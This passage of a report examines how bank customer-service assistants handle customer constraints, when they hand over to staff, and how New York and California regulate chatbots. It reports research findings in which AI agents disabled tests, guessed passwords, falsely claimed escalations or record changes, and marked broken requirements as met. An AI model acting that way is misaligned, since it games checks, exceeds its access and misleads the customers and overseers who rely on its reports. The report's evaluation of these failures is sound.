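The full method allows for several mistakes at once. Suppose each conclusion has a 90% chance of being right, and that two more remedies conflict with both the first and the second. A remedy that conflicts with one conclusion gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and one that conflicts with two gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The weights of all seven remedies add up to 0.423, and the weights of those that conflict with the second conclusion add up to 0.261, so the probability that the second conclusion is wrong is 0.261/0.423, or about 62%. The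 probabilities for the first and third are 23% and 19%. The three probabilities add up to more than 100% because more than one conclusion can be wrong.

Loci then compares the probability that the most doubtful conclusion is wrong with two thresholds. It keeps the conclusion if the probability is below the lower threshold, checks with the user if it is between the two, and drops the conclusion without asking if it is above the higher one. With thresholds of 30% and 80%, for example, the assistant would ask, "Could you get to a post office?"

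The tests were mainly guessing games, in which Llama 3.1 8B tried to identify an animal, food, object or place by asking questions. With Loci, the model needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns after a first failure than with the best alternative, depending on the subject, with an average of 8.1 turns compared with about 20. Some of this advantage came from Loci dropping conclusions without asking the user, which most of the alternatives couldn't do. When every method had to check with the user, Loci's advantage was 35% to 50%.

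Loci's advantage was smaller in conversations closer to customer service, such as searching for a cheap hotel in the east of a city. It needed 2.63 extra turns, 17% fewer than the 3.17 needed by the best alternative. Always dropping the most doubtful conclusion did even better than Loci, because the assistant could recover a lost detail by asking one direct question.

A bank shouldn't copy that policy for stated constraints. If the assistant dropped "no text can reach the customer" without checking, it could offer a texted code again. The customer would lose a turn and have good reason to think the assistant wasn't listening.

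Loci needs a finite list of possible answers, which suits a bank because a bank has a finite list of remedies. But it assumes that the user's situation doesn't change, which is false if a customer recovers their phone. It also assumes that one of the listed answers is right. If a customer has no options left, Loci would cast doubt on things they had described accurately, so an assistant using it should include "none of these" among the possible answers.

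### Reading back, filtering and asking

An operator can also try to catch an infeasible proposal before the customer has to object. The assistant can repeat the constraint back or ask a question before proposing anything, or software can filter the assistant's drafts. These methods differ in what they catch and how many extra turns they take.

| Method | Extra turns | What it can catch | What it can miss |
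|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back in the same message as the proposal | None | Wrong or outdated entries on the list | Proposals that break the constraint anyway |
| Reading back and waiting for a yes | One | The same, before any proposal | The same |
| Filtering drafts | None | Proposals that conflict with the list | Constraints missing from the list |
| Asking a clarifying question | One | Statements with more than one meaning | Anything the assistant doesn't ask about |

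An assistant can repeat a constraint back to the user without adding a turn if it makes its proposal in the same message, as in "Texts won't reach you at the moment, so let's do a video check." It is worth waiting for the user to confirm before doing something hard to undo, such as cancelling a card.

A model can restate a constraint and still make a proposal that doesn't fit it. Kruthof asked the models to end their final proposals with a checklist of the requirements. For five of the models, the judge found 229 cases in which the proposal stretched or broke a requirement on the checklist. The models marked the requirement as met in 223 of these cases and flagged a problem in none. So an operator shouldn't rely on a model's statement that its proposal is suitable.

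Filtering avoids this by having separate software check each draft before the customer sees it, but the software needs the list of constraints to be useful. Zhu compared three versions with the same limits on attempts and text, and most of the benefit came from knowing which requirements the user had cancelled. When the filter lacked that information, 25% of programs still contained the cancelled function. The figure fell to 2.5% when the filter had it and sent the model a report of what to fix. Giving the model the compiled list before it started writing brought the figure to zero.

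In Zhu's test, a program could simply search the code for a function's name, but a bank's filter would have to recognise that "we'll send you a six-digit number" means a texted code. The filter could use a second model to match each draft to a remedy, then look up what that remedy requires. The narrow yes-or-no questions that Mazza and Levi used to judge transcripts would suit this task.

The filter should also be able to block a draft. Kruthof tried having a second model point out broken requirements after each turn, while the user kept asking for improvements. This clearly reduced failures for only one of the four models reported, Gemini Flash-Lite. A bank can be stricter and send only drafts that pass the filter. Customers would wait a little longer for each reply, but they wouldn't have to write anything more.

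Clarifying questions are for cases that neither the list nor the filter can settle, such as "I can't really get to a branch". Whether to ask depends on how likely the proposal is to fail and how much a failure would cost. If *p* is the chance of failure and a failed proposal costs the customer as much as *c* extra turns, then asking first, which costs one turn, is worthwhile when:

*p* × *c* > 1

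This assumes that the customer's answer settles whether the suggestion will work. If a failed suggestion wastes only one turn, asking first never saves time on average, so the assistant may as well make the suggestion. If the customer would waste an afternoon travelling to a branch, the bank might treat that as equal to 20 wasted turns, and asking is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds 5%. The assistant doesn't need to ask about texting a code to a stolen phone, because the filter should block that offer.

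If the filter rejects every remedy the bank offers, writing more drafts won't help. The assistant should first read the constraints back to the customer, in case one is wrong or no longer applies. If the customer confirms them all, no options remain, and the assistant has to stop proposing remedies.

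## When should the assistant stop proposing and hand over to a person?

An assistant should hand a case to a person as soon as no remaining remedy fits what the customer has said. It shouldn't wait for the customer to get angry or ask for a manager, because many customers leave before doing either. Those signals are still useful as a backup, since the assistant may be wrong about which remedies are left.

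### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Any kind of failure, if the customer knows they can ask | Customers who leave without asking |
| The customer repeats a constraint | An assistant that has lost track of it | Customers who object once, or never |
| Attempts reach a limit | Long loops, even with a patient customer | Every useless proposal before the limit |
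| Software detects frustration | Customers who are openly upset | Calm customers, and trouble in its early stages |
| No options remain | Dead ends, before the assistant makes a useless proposal | Constraints or remedies missing from the bank's lists |

A request for a person is the easiest trigger to recognise. Protect Borrowers reports that New York City has moved to ban doom loops, so operators may soon have less freedom to ignore such requests. But the assistant can't rely on customers to ask for a person. It also can't rely on them to repeat themselves, since customers of the Taiwanese bank's chatbot seldom did.

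A limit on attempts doesn't depend on what the customer says, but the operator has to decide what counts as the same attempt. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) suggests handing over when software calls the same tool with the same inputs more than, say, three times. If a customer's phone has been stolen, an assistant could offer a texted code, then a call to the same number, then the authenticator app without triggering that rule, although all three need the phone. A bank should therefore count failures by the constraint that caused them. Even then, a limit of three gives a customer with no options three useless proposals, and it may cut off another customer just before a remedy that works.

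Suppose the locked-out customer says in their first three messages that they are abroad and that a thief took their phone and passport. If the bank keeps a list of what each remedy requires, its software can determine at the third message that the customer can't use any of them, before the customer has asked for a person, repeated anything or shown anger.

### What happens when the handoff waits for anger

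The best evidence on timing comes from an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which dates from August 2024 and involved 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI system that handled routine chats, while the others handled every chat themselves.

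Software passed a chat to the supervising worker if the AI couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers could also step in earlier on their own judgement. The researchers compared each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start, matching them on factors including the type of problem, the worker's record and the emotion in the customer's first message.

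| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Difference in rating (five-point scale) | Difference in customers returning within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | None detected | None detected |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | None detected |

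Handoffs for frustration tended to come late in the chat and had the worst outcomes. Workers also seemed to try less hard after them. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 when the AI couldn't handle the request, and took less initiative in asking questions and offering solutions. They still showed about as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when they think it is too late to fix the conversation.

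Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI, but not the reason for each handoff. Some customers may have become angry because their problems were hard, and might have been unhappy with a person's help too. Customers also gave low ratings when the AI finished alone, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so part of the drop may be because they disliked how the AI wrote. Disliking the writing is a weaker explanation for the extra repeat contacts. The evidence favours early handoffs but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from timing.

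### When another attempt is worthwhile

A calculation shows when the assistant should try again. Let *p* be the chance that its next proposal works, *h* the cost of a human contact, and *c* the harm to the customer from one more failure, including wasted time and annoyance.

Handing over now costs *h*. Trying first costs nothing extra if the proposal works. If it fails, the customer loses *c* and the bank still has to pay for a human contact, so the expected cost of trying is (1 − *p*) × (*h* + *c*). This is less than *h* when:

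*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The left side is what the bank can expect to save, and the right side is what the customer can expect to lose. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* > *c* / (*h* + *c*)

If a human contact costs $6 and a failed attempt costs the customer $1.50, another attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 1.50/(6 + 1.50), or 20%. If the bank's best remedy has a 50% chance of working, the next best 30% and the third 10%, the assistant should try the first two and hand over to a person if both fail.

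When no options remain, *p* is zero, so the left side is zero too, and the assistant should hand over at once if the customer's time is worth anything. This is why the last trigger in the table doesn't need a threshold. Signs of frustration can still affect the calculation, because they suggest that another failure would cost the customer more. If *c* rises to $4, the next proposal needs a 40% chance of success.

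The calculation covers only the next step, so the assistant should also count the value of the answers to its questions. Asking "Do you still have your passport?" does not solve the problem, but the answer may reveal a remedy that does.

A firm that sets *c* at zero never has a reason to stop while *p* is above zero. It will accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, because the other 99 attempts cost it nothing. A loose containment target can even reward proposals that have no chance of success, because customers who give up count as contained. Suppose 14.9% of customers gave up after a useless proposal, the same share as left the Taiwanese bank's chatbot after a first failure. If they never contacted an employee, each useless proposal would save the firm about $0.89 on average (0.149 × $6). A firm can remove this incentive by counting a case as contained only when the customer confirms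 that the problem is solved.

### Whether models can judge this themselves

A language model could apply the same rule if it knew *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight models decide between acting and escalating. In their version of the rule, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below:

1 − (cost of a person's time / cost of an error)

This gives the same answer for the bank. An error costs *h* + *c* because the customer wastes a turn and then still needs a person. The threshold is therefore 1 − 6/7.50 = 0.2.

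The models had to predict recorded decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included a clue with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, which tended to act even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it was over 100%, meaning that they would usually escalate even when certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

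Without the clue, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. A model's confidence also didn't predict how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, usually overestimated its accuracy but still escalated often.

The researchers then tried to correct two of the models by telling them that an error was four times as bad as escalating, giving them more room to reason, or both. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

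| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. After learning from examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the clue and calculate the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on films, which the examples didn't cover. But when the researchers removed the clue, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still right, but it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as escalating.

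These were yes-or-no predictions rather than conversations with customers, but they suggest that a model can learn the rule fairly easily and that the hard part is knowing *p*. Nobody can tell a bank's assistant that a video check has a 43% chance of working for a particular customer. If no options remain on the list, though, *p* is zero, and the software can determine this without the model, provided the list is correct.

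A model may also carry on after it has seen that it can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and then blocked the repairs, for instance by making the files read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, the agents collected enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs. In a third of the runs, they still used up their whole budget, normally 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

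Giving the agents a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share that ran out of budget from 34.0% to 6.7% but caused a few needless handoffs. One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool and did better when separate software prompted it to reconsider its remaining work. A bank's assistant also needs a way to hand over and permission to use it, and the software should start the handoff itself if the model keeps proposing things after the list is empty.

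### How two companies decide

In the deployed customer-service system that Wu and colleagues describe, fixed code decides when to hand a customer over to a person. A language model can signal that the customer may need one, but the code makes the decision using counters that persist across messages. The counters record how often the assistant has asked for clarification and whether the customer has requested a person. A single message containing the word "agent" therefore doesn't trigger a handover by itself, and the assistant can't keep asking questions indefinitely.

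A change of topic resets the counters along with the rest of the stored state, which is a weakness when a customer has several problems. A bank could keep resetting the count of clarifying questions but carry a separate count of infeasible proposals from one topic to the next. Wu and colleagues show how to build a handover policy, but they don't publish their thresholds or measure how often the system handed over at the right time.

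Atreya and colleagues describe a fraud triage assistant at NatWest in which a second component, also built on a language model, watches for reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer wanting to stop or showing signs of vulnerability. The component then directs the customer to a more suitable route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

The handoff component's precision and recall were both above 90% for all the main reasons for a handoff. Precision is the share of its handoffs that were right, and recall is the share of necessary handoffs that it made. Atreya and colleagues measured these with phrases designed to trigger a handoff, so live results could be quite different. For example, if half the test conversations needed a handoff, and the component was right on 90% of those that did and 90% of those that didn't, its precision would be 90%. If only 5% of live conversations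 needed one, the same component would correctly hand over 45 in every 1,000 and wrongly hand over 95, so its precision would fall to 32%.

The NatWest study also gives a reason not to rely on frustration as a trigger for handover. Human experts and an automated judge agreed only about 60% of the time on subjective qualities such as frustration and empathy, and random yes-or-no ratings would agree half the time.

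A phone line is a good route for many fraud victims, but for the locked-out customer it is another infeasible proposal. Mazza and Levi use a stricter definition of escalation, which includes a live transfer, a ticket that a specialist will handle, or a promise that a person will get in touch, but excludes giving the customer a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page.

### What the handoff should contain

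Customers shouldn't have to repeat to an employee what they have already told an assistant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things to pass on: the original request word for word, what the assistant has done and tried, why it is escalating, everything needed to resume the work, and a suggested next step that the recipient can ignore. The list is for AI agents in general and has no separate item for what a customer can't do. A bank should add one, because otherwise the employee may begin by offering to text a code to a customer who can't receive texts.

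| Item | What the employee might see |
|---|---|
| Problem | "I can't log in. My phone was stolen." |
| Stated constraints | Says they have no phone or passport and are abroad until the 30th |
| Attempts made | Offered a video check; the customer said the thief took the passport too |
| Reason for transfer | No remaining options |
| Recipient | An employee who can approve another way of proving identity |
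| If nobody is available | Case number, and a reply by email before 10 a.m. tomorrow |

The last two items concern what happens after the transfer. An employee who can offer only the same remedies as the assistant won't be able to resolve the case either, so it has to go to someone who can approve an exception or give a final refusal. If nobody is available, the bank should say when it will reply and use a channel the customer can still reach, since promising to call the stolen phone would repeat the original mistake.

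*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three products that pass information to staff: Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation and relevant data, Salesforce's Agentforce preserves the full history of an email exchange, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary. None of the three examples includes a check that the employee has understood the case. The employee can check by reading the constraints back to the user before proposing anything: "I can see that you have no phone or passport and that you're abroad until the 30th."

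Having software fill in the list of attempts from the conversation's log is safer than having a model write it from memory. Chen and colleagues found that coding agents' tickets nearly always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had checked. Without that information, an employee may repeat a step that has already failed.

### Handoffs that never happened

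An assistant may also tell a customer that it has passed on their case when it hasn't. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 41 office tasks in a simulated company, three times each. In one task, a user asked the model to escalate a support ticket by raising its priority, adding a note and alerting colleagues. The system rejected all three actions, so a model that reported escalating the ticket was scored as making a false claim. In other tasks, models could falsely claim to have sent a customer's refund request to the finance department.

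All 19 models made a false claim in at least one run, and false claims occurred in 290 of the 2,304 runs. That count includes every kind of false claim, such as those about missing files and updated records, so it isn't a rate of false escalations. The tasks were also designed to elicit misconduct. Still, the system's responses usually made clear to the model that the action had been refused and nothing had changed. Even so, in 10 of 57 runs of one task, models reported to a clinic that they had corrected a patient's allergy record.

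A false escalation can hurt the customer more than being told "I can't help with this", which may prompt them to look for another route. A customer who is told "A colleague will email you" will wait. The bank may not notice the problem either, since no ticket exists and the customer has stopped writing.

Sadon and colleagues recommend logging the results of every action outside the model and checking the system after the model reports a change. For a handoff, the bank can go further and stop the model from announcing it. Software would create the ticket, confirm that a team has received it, and only then show the customer the case number. If the software fails to create the ticket, it would show the customer the fallback instead.

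Sometimes the operator is responsible for the falsehood. In another task, the company instructs the assistant never to say a refund was denied, but to say that the finance department is reviewing it. The company's policy doesn't allow the refund, and nobody has sent the request to that department. A better model can't fix this unless it disobeys the instruction.

### Costs and queues

The last trigger applies to few conversations, which matters because employees are expensive and a handoff is of little use if the customer then waits for an hour. The imaginary bank described earlier has 40,000 conversations a month, 2,400 of them with a stated constraint. If one in ten of those customers has no options left, the trigger produces 240 handoffs a month, which cost $1,440 at $6 each. Some of these customers would have reached an employee anyway, after more trouble.

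A queue does make it more worthwhile to try remedies that might work. If waiting for an employee costs the customer *w*, handing over costs *h* + *w*, and another attempt is worthwhile when:

*p* > *c* / (*h* + *w* + *c*)

If *w* is $3, the threshold in the example falls from 20% to about 14%. When *p* is zero, the queue makes no difference to the decision, because a useless proposal only makes the customer join it later. The bank can also put the customer in the queue while the assistant keeps trying remedies that might work.

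Some cases need only a short answer from an employee. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a way for an assistant to ask a person a question during a task, with fixed answers and a default if nobody replies in time. A bank's assistant could ask an employee whether the bank will accept a driving licence in place of a passport for a video check. The default should be no, since an unanswered question shouldn't weaken the identity check.

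The same proposal treats frequent escalations as a sign of missing tools or unclear policies. If 100 of the 240 customers have lost both phone and passport abroad, the bank probably needs a new recovery procedure more than extra staff.

### Needless transfers

Assistants can also hand over too readily. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a simulated airline customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The assistant finds that the airline's policy forbids a refund and prepares to decline, but transfers the customer when they insist on a supervisor. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) calls this kind of mistake a premature transfer, meaning that the assistant could have completed or refused the request itself. It also covers assistants that repeatedly call for a transfer and trap the customer.

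The airline doesn't offer the remedy its customer wants, and the customer has said nothing that rules out the remedies it does offer, so a clear refusal with a reason is a proper answer. The locked-out customer, by contrast, is probably entitled to get into their account and lacks only a way to prove it.

Tests like these rightly penalise an assistant that transfers customers to avoid saying no. But if a real customer still asks for a person after a clear refusal, connecting them is often reasonable. The flight record might be wrong, and the airline customer has no other way to show that.

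### Fraudsters also lose their phones

If customers who say they have no phone, no passport and no way to visit a branch are reliably passed to an employee who can make exceptions, fraudsters will say the same. This is a serious objection to handing over to a person, because an employee may be easier to persuade than software that accepts only a correct code. Atreya and colleagues cite industry figures showing that unauthorised fraud in the UK is rising by over 10% a year.

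However, the alternative is no safer if the assistant keeps offering codes that the customer can't receive. This delays a fraudster only briefly, but an honest customer may stay locked out while a thief uses their phone. The bank should send these cases to a team trained to recognise fraud, which should require proof at least as strong as the proof it replaces. The bank can also ask for less proof to block payments than to restore access, because a false report does less damage and the bank can reverse the block.

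The handoff note also has to separate what the customer said from what the bank has checked. "Says their phone was stolen" is accurate, but a busy employee may read "phone stolen" as an established fact. Models are prone to confusing the two. In one task by Sadon and colleagues, a customer comments on a ticket that the company has already approved a 20% credit, but the company's records show that it hasn't. All 19 models were misled by at least one record of this general kind, in 266 runs altogether.

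### When a payment is still too high

Lenders face the same decision when borrowers fall behind. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), lenders are using AI to handle requests for more time or smaller payments. The AI can arrange payments within the lender's rules or help a borrower choose a hardship programme, and staff review cases where the borrower still can't afford the terms.

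A borrower who says a payment is "still too much" has stated a limit without giving a number. The assistant should ask what they can pay, because otherwise it may offer $340, $320 and then $300 a month to someone who has $220. If the lender's rules don't let the assistant go below $260, it has nothing to offer this borrower and should hand over immediately. The employee needs both figures and the authority to go below $260. The borrower may be bargaining, but an employee who can look at their income and bills can judge that better than the assistant.

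An affordable payment can also be a bad deal. As PYMNTS notes, extending a car loan can add interest and leave extra payments at the end. For example, a $12,000 loan at 10% interest costs about $387 a month over three years and $255 over five, but the total interest rises from about $1,940 to $3,300. A borrower who says $387 is too much has not ruled out the five-year loan. The assistant should state the extra cost when it proposes the longer term, so the borrower can decide whether to accept it or ask a person about other help.

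## What must a company offer a customer who is stuck?

From January 2027, large companies serving Californians must give customers a way to ask for a person. New York City has proposed a rule that would also penalise businesses whose automated systems keep giving useless answers. Neither rule clearly forbids suggesting, once, something the customer can't do, so a bank could probably comply with both and still offer to call a customer back on their stolen phone.

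### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rule on 20 October 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. It would cover customer service systems in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that this includes old phone menus as well as AI assistants. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a chat in which software drafts every message and an employee approves each one.

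Businesses would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The proposed rules on bad answers and on leaving the automated system matter more to a customer who is already stuck.

A business that promises customer service would break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong answers. The proposal classes this as both a deceptive and an unconscionable trade practice. The second classification would let the department challenge the practice as unconscionable, which it can't do until it completes a lengthy rulemaking, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The department can already act against deception. It has sued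 CarGurus, a car-comparison site, partly over an AI chatbot it considers misleading, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

The way out would be a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue for a person and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives instead:

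- the hours when staff are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply

Sundaram describes the route to a person as a requirement, but Chatbots Behaving Badly gives a more detailed account in which the rule is slightly less strict. The city would presume that a business without such a route is breaking the rule, but the business could try to prove otherwise, for example by arguing that its system solves every problem customers bring to it.

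Businesses would also have to record how many interactions their systems resolved without a single-step transfer, and how many were with customers who had used the same system in the previous 72 hours. Their logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative. A locked-out customer who gives up on Monday morning and tries again on Wednesday evening would count as a repeat contact, but one who waits until Friday for a new SIM card would not. These figures don't include what customers said they couldn't do, so the city couldn't use them to calculate a rate of infeasible proposals. An inspector could still use them to decide which conversations to read first.

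The fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Their effect depends on what counts as one violation. If each stuck customer counts separately, a bank that saves $6 by preventing a customer from reaching an employee risks a fine of up to $3,500. If a badly designed system counts as a single violation no matter how many customers it affects, the bank recovers a $3,500 fine after preventing about 580 customers from reaching an employee. The department can also ask a court to order changes or make a business compensate its customers, according to WilmerHale.

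All of this could still change. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. Samuel Levine, who runs the department, has said the starting date depends on how many comments arrive, and that companies will then get a transition period.

Two related bills would strengthen the rule. The Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, introduced on 12 November, would let the department challenge unconscionable practices without writing a rule first. It covers practices that unfairly take advantage of a consumer's lack of "knowledge, ability, experience or capacity". A customer without a phone lacks the ability to read a texted code, but the department would have to show that the bank was taking advantage of this rather than making a mistake. Newsroom America reports that the POWER Act would let consumers sue businesses themselves.

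### California's law

Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration calls the New York rule the first of its kind in the country. California had passed AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots, three weeks earlier, but it doesn't regulate the quality of their answers. AB 1609 became law on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Slashdot, *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers*, 2026).

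The statute, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces in full, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the US. It protects people whose account address is in California. These businesses must let customers ask for a person on every platform where they provide customer service, at least during regular business hours. A business can meet this requirement by recognising commonly understood commands, so typing "agent" should work.

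Once a customer asks, the business must make a good faith effort either to connect them to an employee within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day, when an employee will call or otherwise connect with them. After the first connection, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour, including queues for escalation.

The duty to make a "good faith effort" is weaker than the right to reach a person that news reports describe. A business meets this duty by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance. If those standards fail on a busy afternoon and a customer waits 40 minutes, the business may still have complied with the law.

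The law also has many exceptions:

- The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.
- Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, appointments, billing or insurance.
- Consumer reporting agencies, which compile people's credit records, are exempt.
- Some phone and water services are exempt if they comply with state utility rules.
- A business isn't liable for failures due to emergencies, outages or other events beyond its control.

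AB 1609 exempts consumer reporting agencies, so it would probably not have helped the customer who complained to the CFPB about a supposedly unfrozen credit report. The chatbot in that case seems likely to have belonged to a credit bureau. Under a separate rule, pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. That would more than satisfy the New Yorker who told the city that a pharmacy voicemail inbox would be enough.

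Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who asks for a person and never gets one can't sue under it.

Customer Experience Dive reports that food delivery platforms in California can use automated systems for complaints, but must let customers connect promptly with a person if automation can't address the issue. That duty depends on whether the system can help, not just on whether the customer asks for a person. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring a handover when no options remain, but it doesn't apply to banks.

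### How the locked-out customer would fare

Suppose the customer has an account with a large bank that serves both New York and California. The table shows how each rule would probably treat the bank's mistakes. It includes the food delivery law as if that law covered banks.

| Rule | Offers a texted code once | Keeps offering it | Provides no way to reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York proposal | Probably allowed | Probably a violation | Presumed violation |
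| California's AB 1609 | Allowed | Allowed, if the customer can ask for a person | Violation during business hours |
| Food delivery law, if it covered banks | Allowed | Allowed, if the customer can connect with a person | Violation once automation can't solve the problem |

The word "repeatedly" in New York's proposal probably excludes a single bad offer, but the bank would have a harder time defending a third. It could argue that a texted code is relevant to a question about logging in, but that defence is weak once the customer has written, "I just told you my phone was stolen." Even if the assistant suggests a different use of the stolen phone each time, a regulator could reasonably count all three offers, because the proposal covers unresponsive answers as well as irrelevant ones.

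AB 1609 gives the bank no reason to improve its assistant's answers. The assistant could offer the code ten times and still comply, as long as the customer could type "agent" at any point. The customer also has to know to ask for an agent.

Both texts let a company offer alternatives that the customer cannot use. Under New York's rule, a bank with no staff free at night could offer a phone number or a callback to a customer who has no phone. In California, the bank could book an appointment and then call the customer's stolen phone. An April version of AB 1609 would have prevented this. It let customers choose whether to communicate with the employee by text, email or phone, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not give them that choice. A helpful bank would offer email or live chat to a customer on a borrowed laptop,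 but it could apparently comply without doing so.

A customer who asks for a person at 4 p.m. on Friday could get an appointment for 4 p.m. on Monday, leaving the thief with the phone all weekend. Whether AB 1609 protects the customer depends on the address on the account, so being abroad makes no difference.

AB 1609 defines services as those that customers pay for, and it excludes services with a free option that people can pay to upgrade. A bank that also sells a premium account could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover its free current account. The customer could reply that they pay overdraft or card fees. Prosecutors or courts would have to settle this, unless the attorney general does so first.

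### Objections from businesses

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to AB 1609. In April, CalChamber (2026) called the bill's requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous". In June, after the bill was amended, CalChamber still objected that large businesses would face significant costs, service might get worse, and consumers might pay more.

The cost depends heavily on how many people ask for an employee. At the $6 per human contact assumed earlier, 2,000 extra requests a month would cost $144,000 a year, which is less than 0.03% of the revenue of the smallest business the law covers. A business with millions of customer contacts could pay far more, and it would also have to keep enough staff for busy periods.

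Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* makes a stronger version of the objection. It criticises an earlier draft of the bill that required a connection within five minutes and limited total hold times to ten minutes. Companies use chatbots partly to handle peaks in demand for customer service, and a strict limit would make them employ people for those peaks instead.

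The limit on waiting time affects how many employees a company needs. Suppose a bank normally gets 60 requests an hour to talk to a person, each taking ten minutes, which keeps ten employees busy. One day an outage produces 300 requests, spread evenly over an hour. To answer everyone within five minutes, the bank would need about 47 employees. With a 15-minute limit, it would need about 40. If it can instead give appointments to the 240 customers its usual staff can't serve, it needs only four extra employees for ten hours the next day.

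The limit rose from five minutes to 15 during negotiations. GovTech reports that lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour, and Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, compromised. In the example, though, that change saves far less than allowing appointments. The final law therefore resolves much of the objection about peaks, but a customer with an urgent problem may have to wait until the next business day.

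The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected more narrowly that the bill would cover services one business sells to another. The final text mostly resolves this by protecting only natural persons and exempting lines reserved for other businesses.

Vague wording is harder to fix. A bank can measure whether it connected someone within 15 minutes, but not whether its assistant answered "unreasonably". New York could set a number, such as three useless answers, but then an assistant could give two and start again with different wording. The city could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples, including one in which a customer has already said a remedy won't work.

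California's clearer limit has its own enforcement problem. Reason Foundation pointed out that the draft didn't require businesses to log or report response times, which would make repeated violations hard to prove, and the final law doesn't either. A prosecutor could collect complaints, but would need the company's records to learn how long most people waited. New York's proposed logs would make such an investigation easier.

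### Reaching a person who can't help

Some critics think these rules require too little. Chatbots Behaving Badly objects that New York's logs would show whether a customer reached a person, but not whether that person corrected the charge or returned the promised call. A bank could therefore have excellent records even if its employees told every locked-out customer to wait for a texted code.

California's definition of a customer service agent leaves the same gap. It includes any employee, contractor or representative who provides direct service or support, even if they can't approve a refund or another way of proving identity. The one-hour limit on total waiting should help a customer who has to be transferred to someone more senior, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone they reach can decide the case, or that they won't have to explain the theft again each time.

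A law could require companies to make a decision within a set time, rather than to offer a conversation. The bank might have three business days to restore the locked-out customer's access or refuse with reasons. This requirement would be closer to what the customer needs, and the bank could use software, staff or both to meet it. But a bank under pressure to decide quickly might refuse honest customers who need more time to prove who they are, or let in a thief with a convincing story. The law could reduce both risks by letting the bank extend the deadline if it explains what proof it still needs and offers a feasible way to supply it.

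### What a model's developer promises

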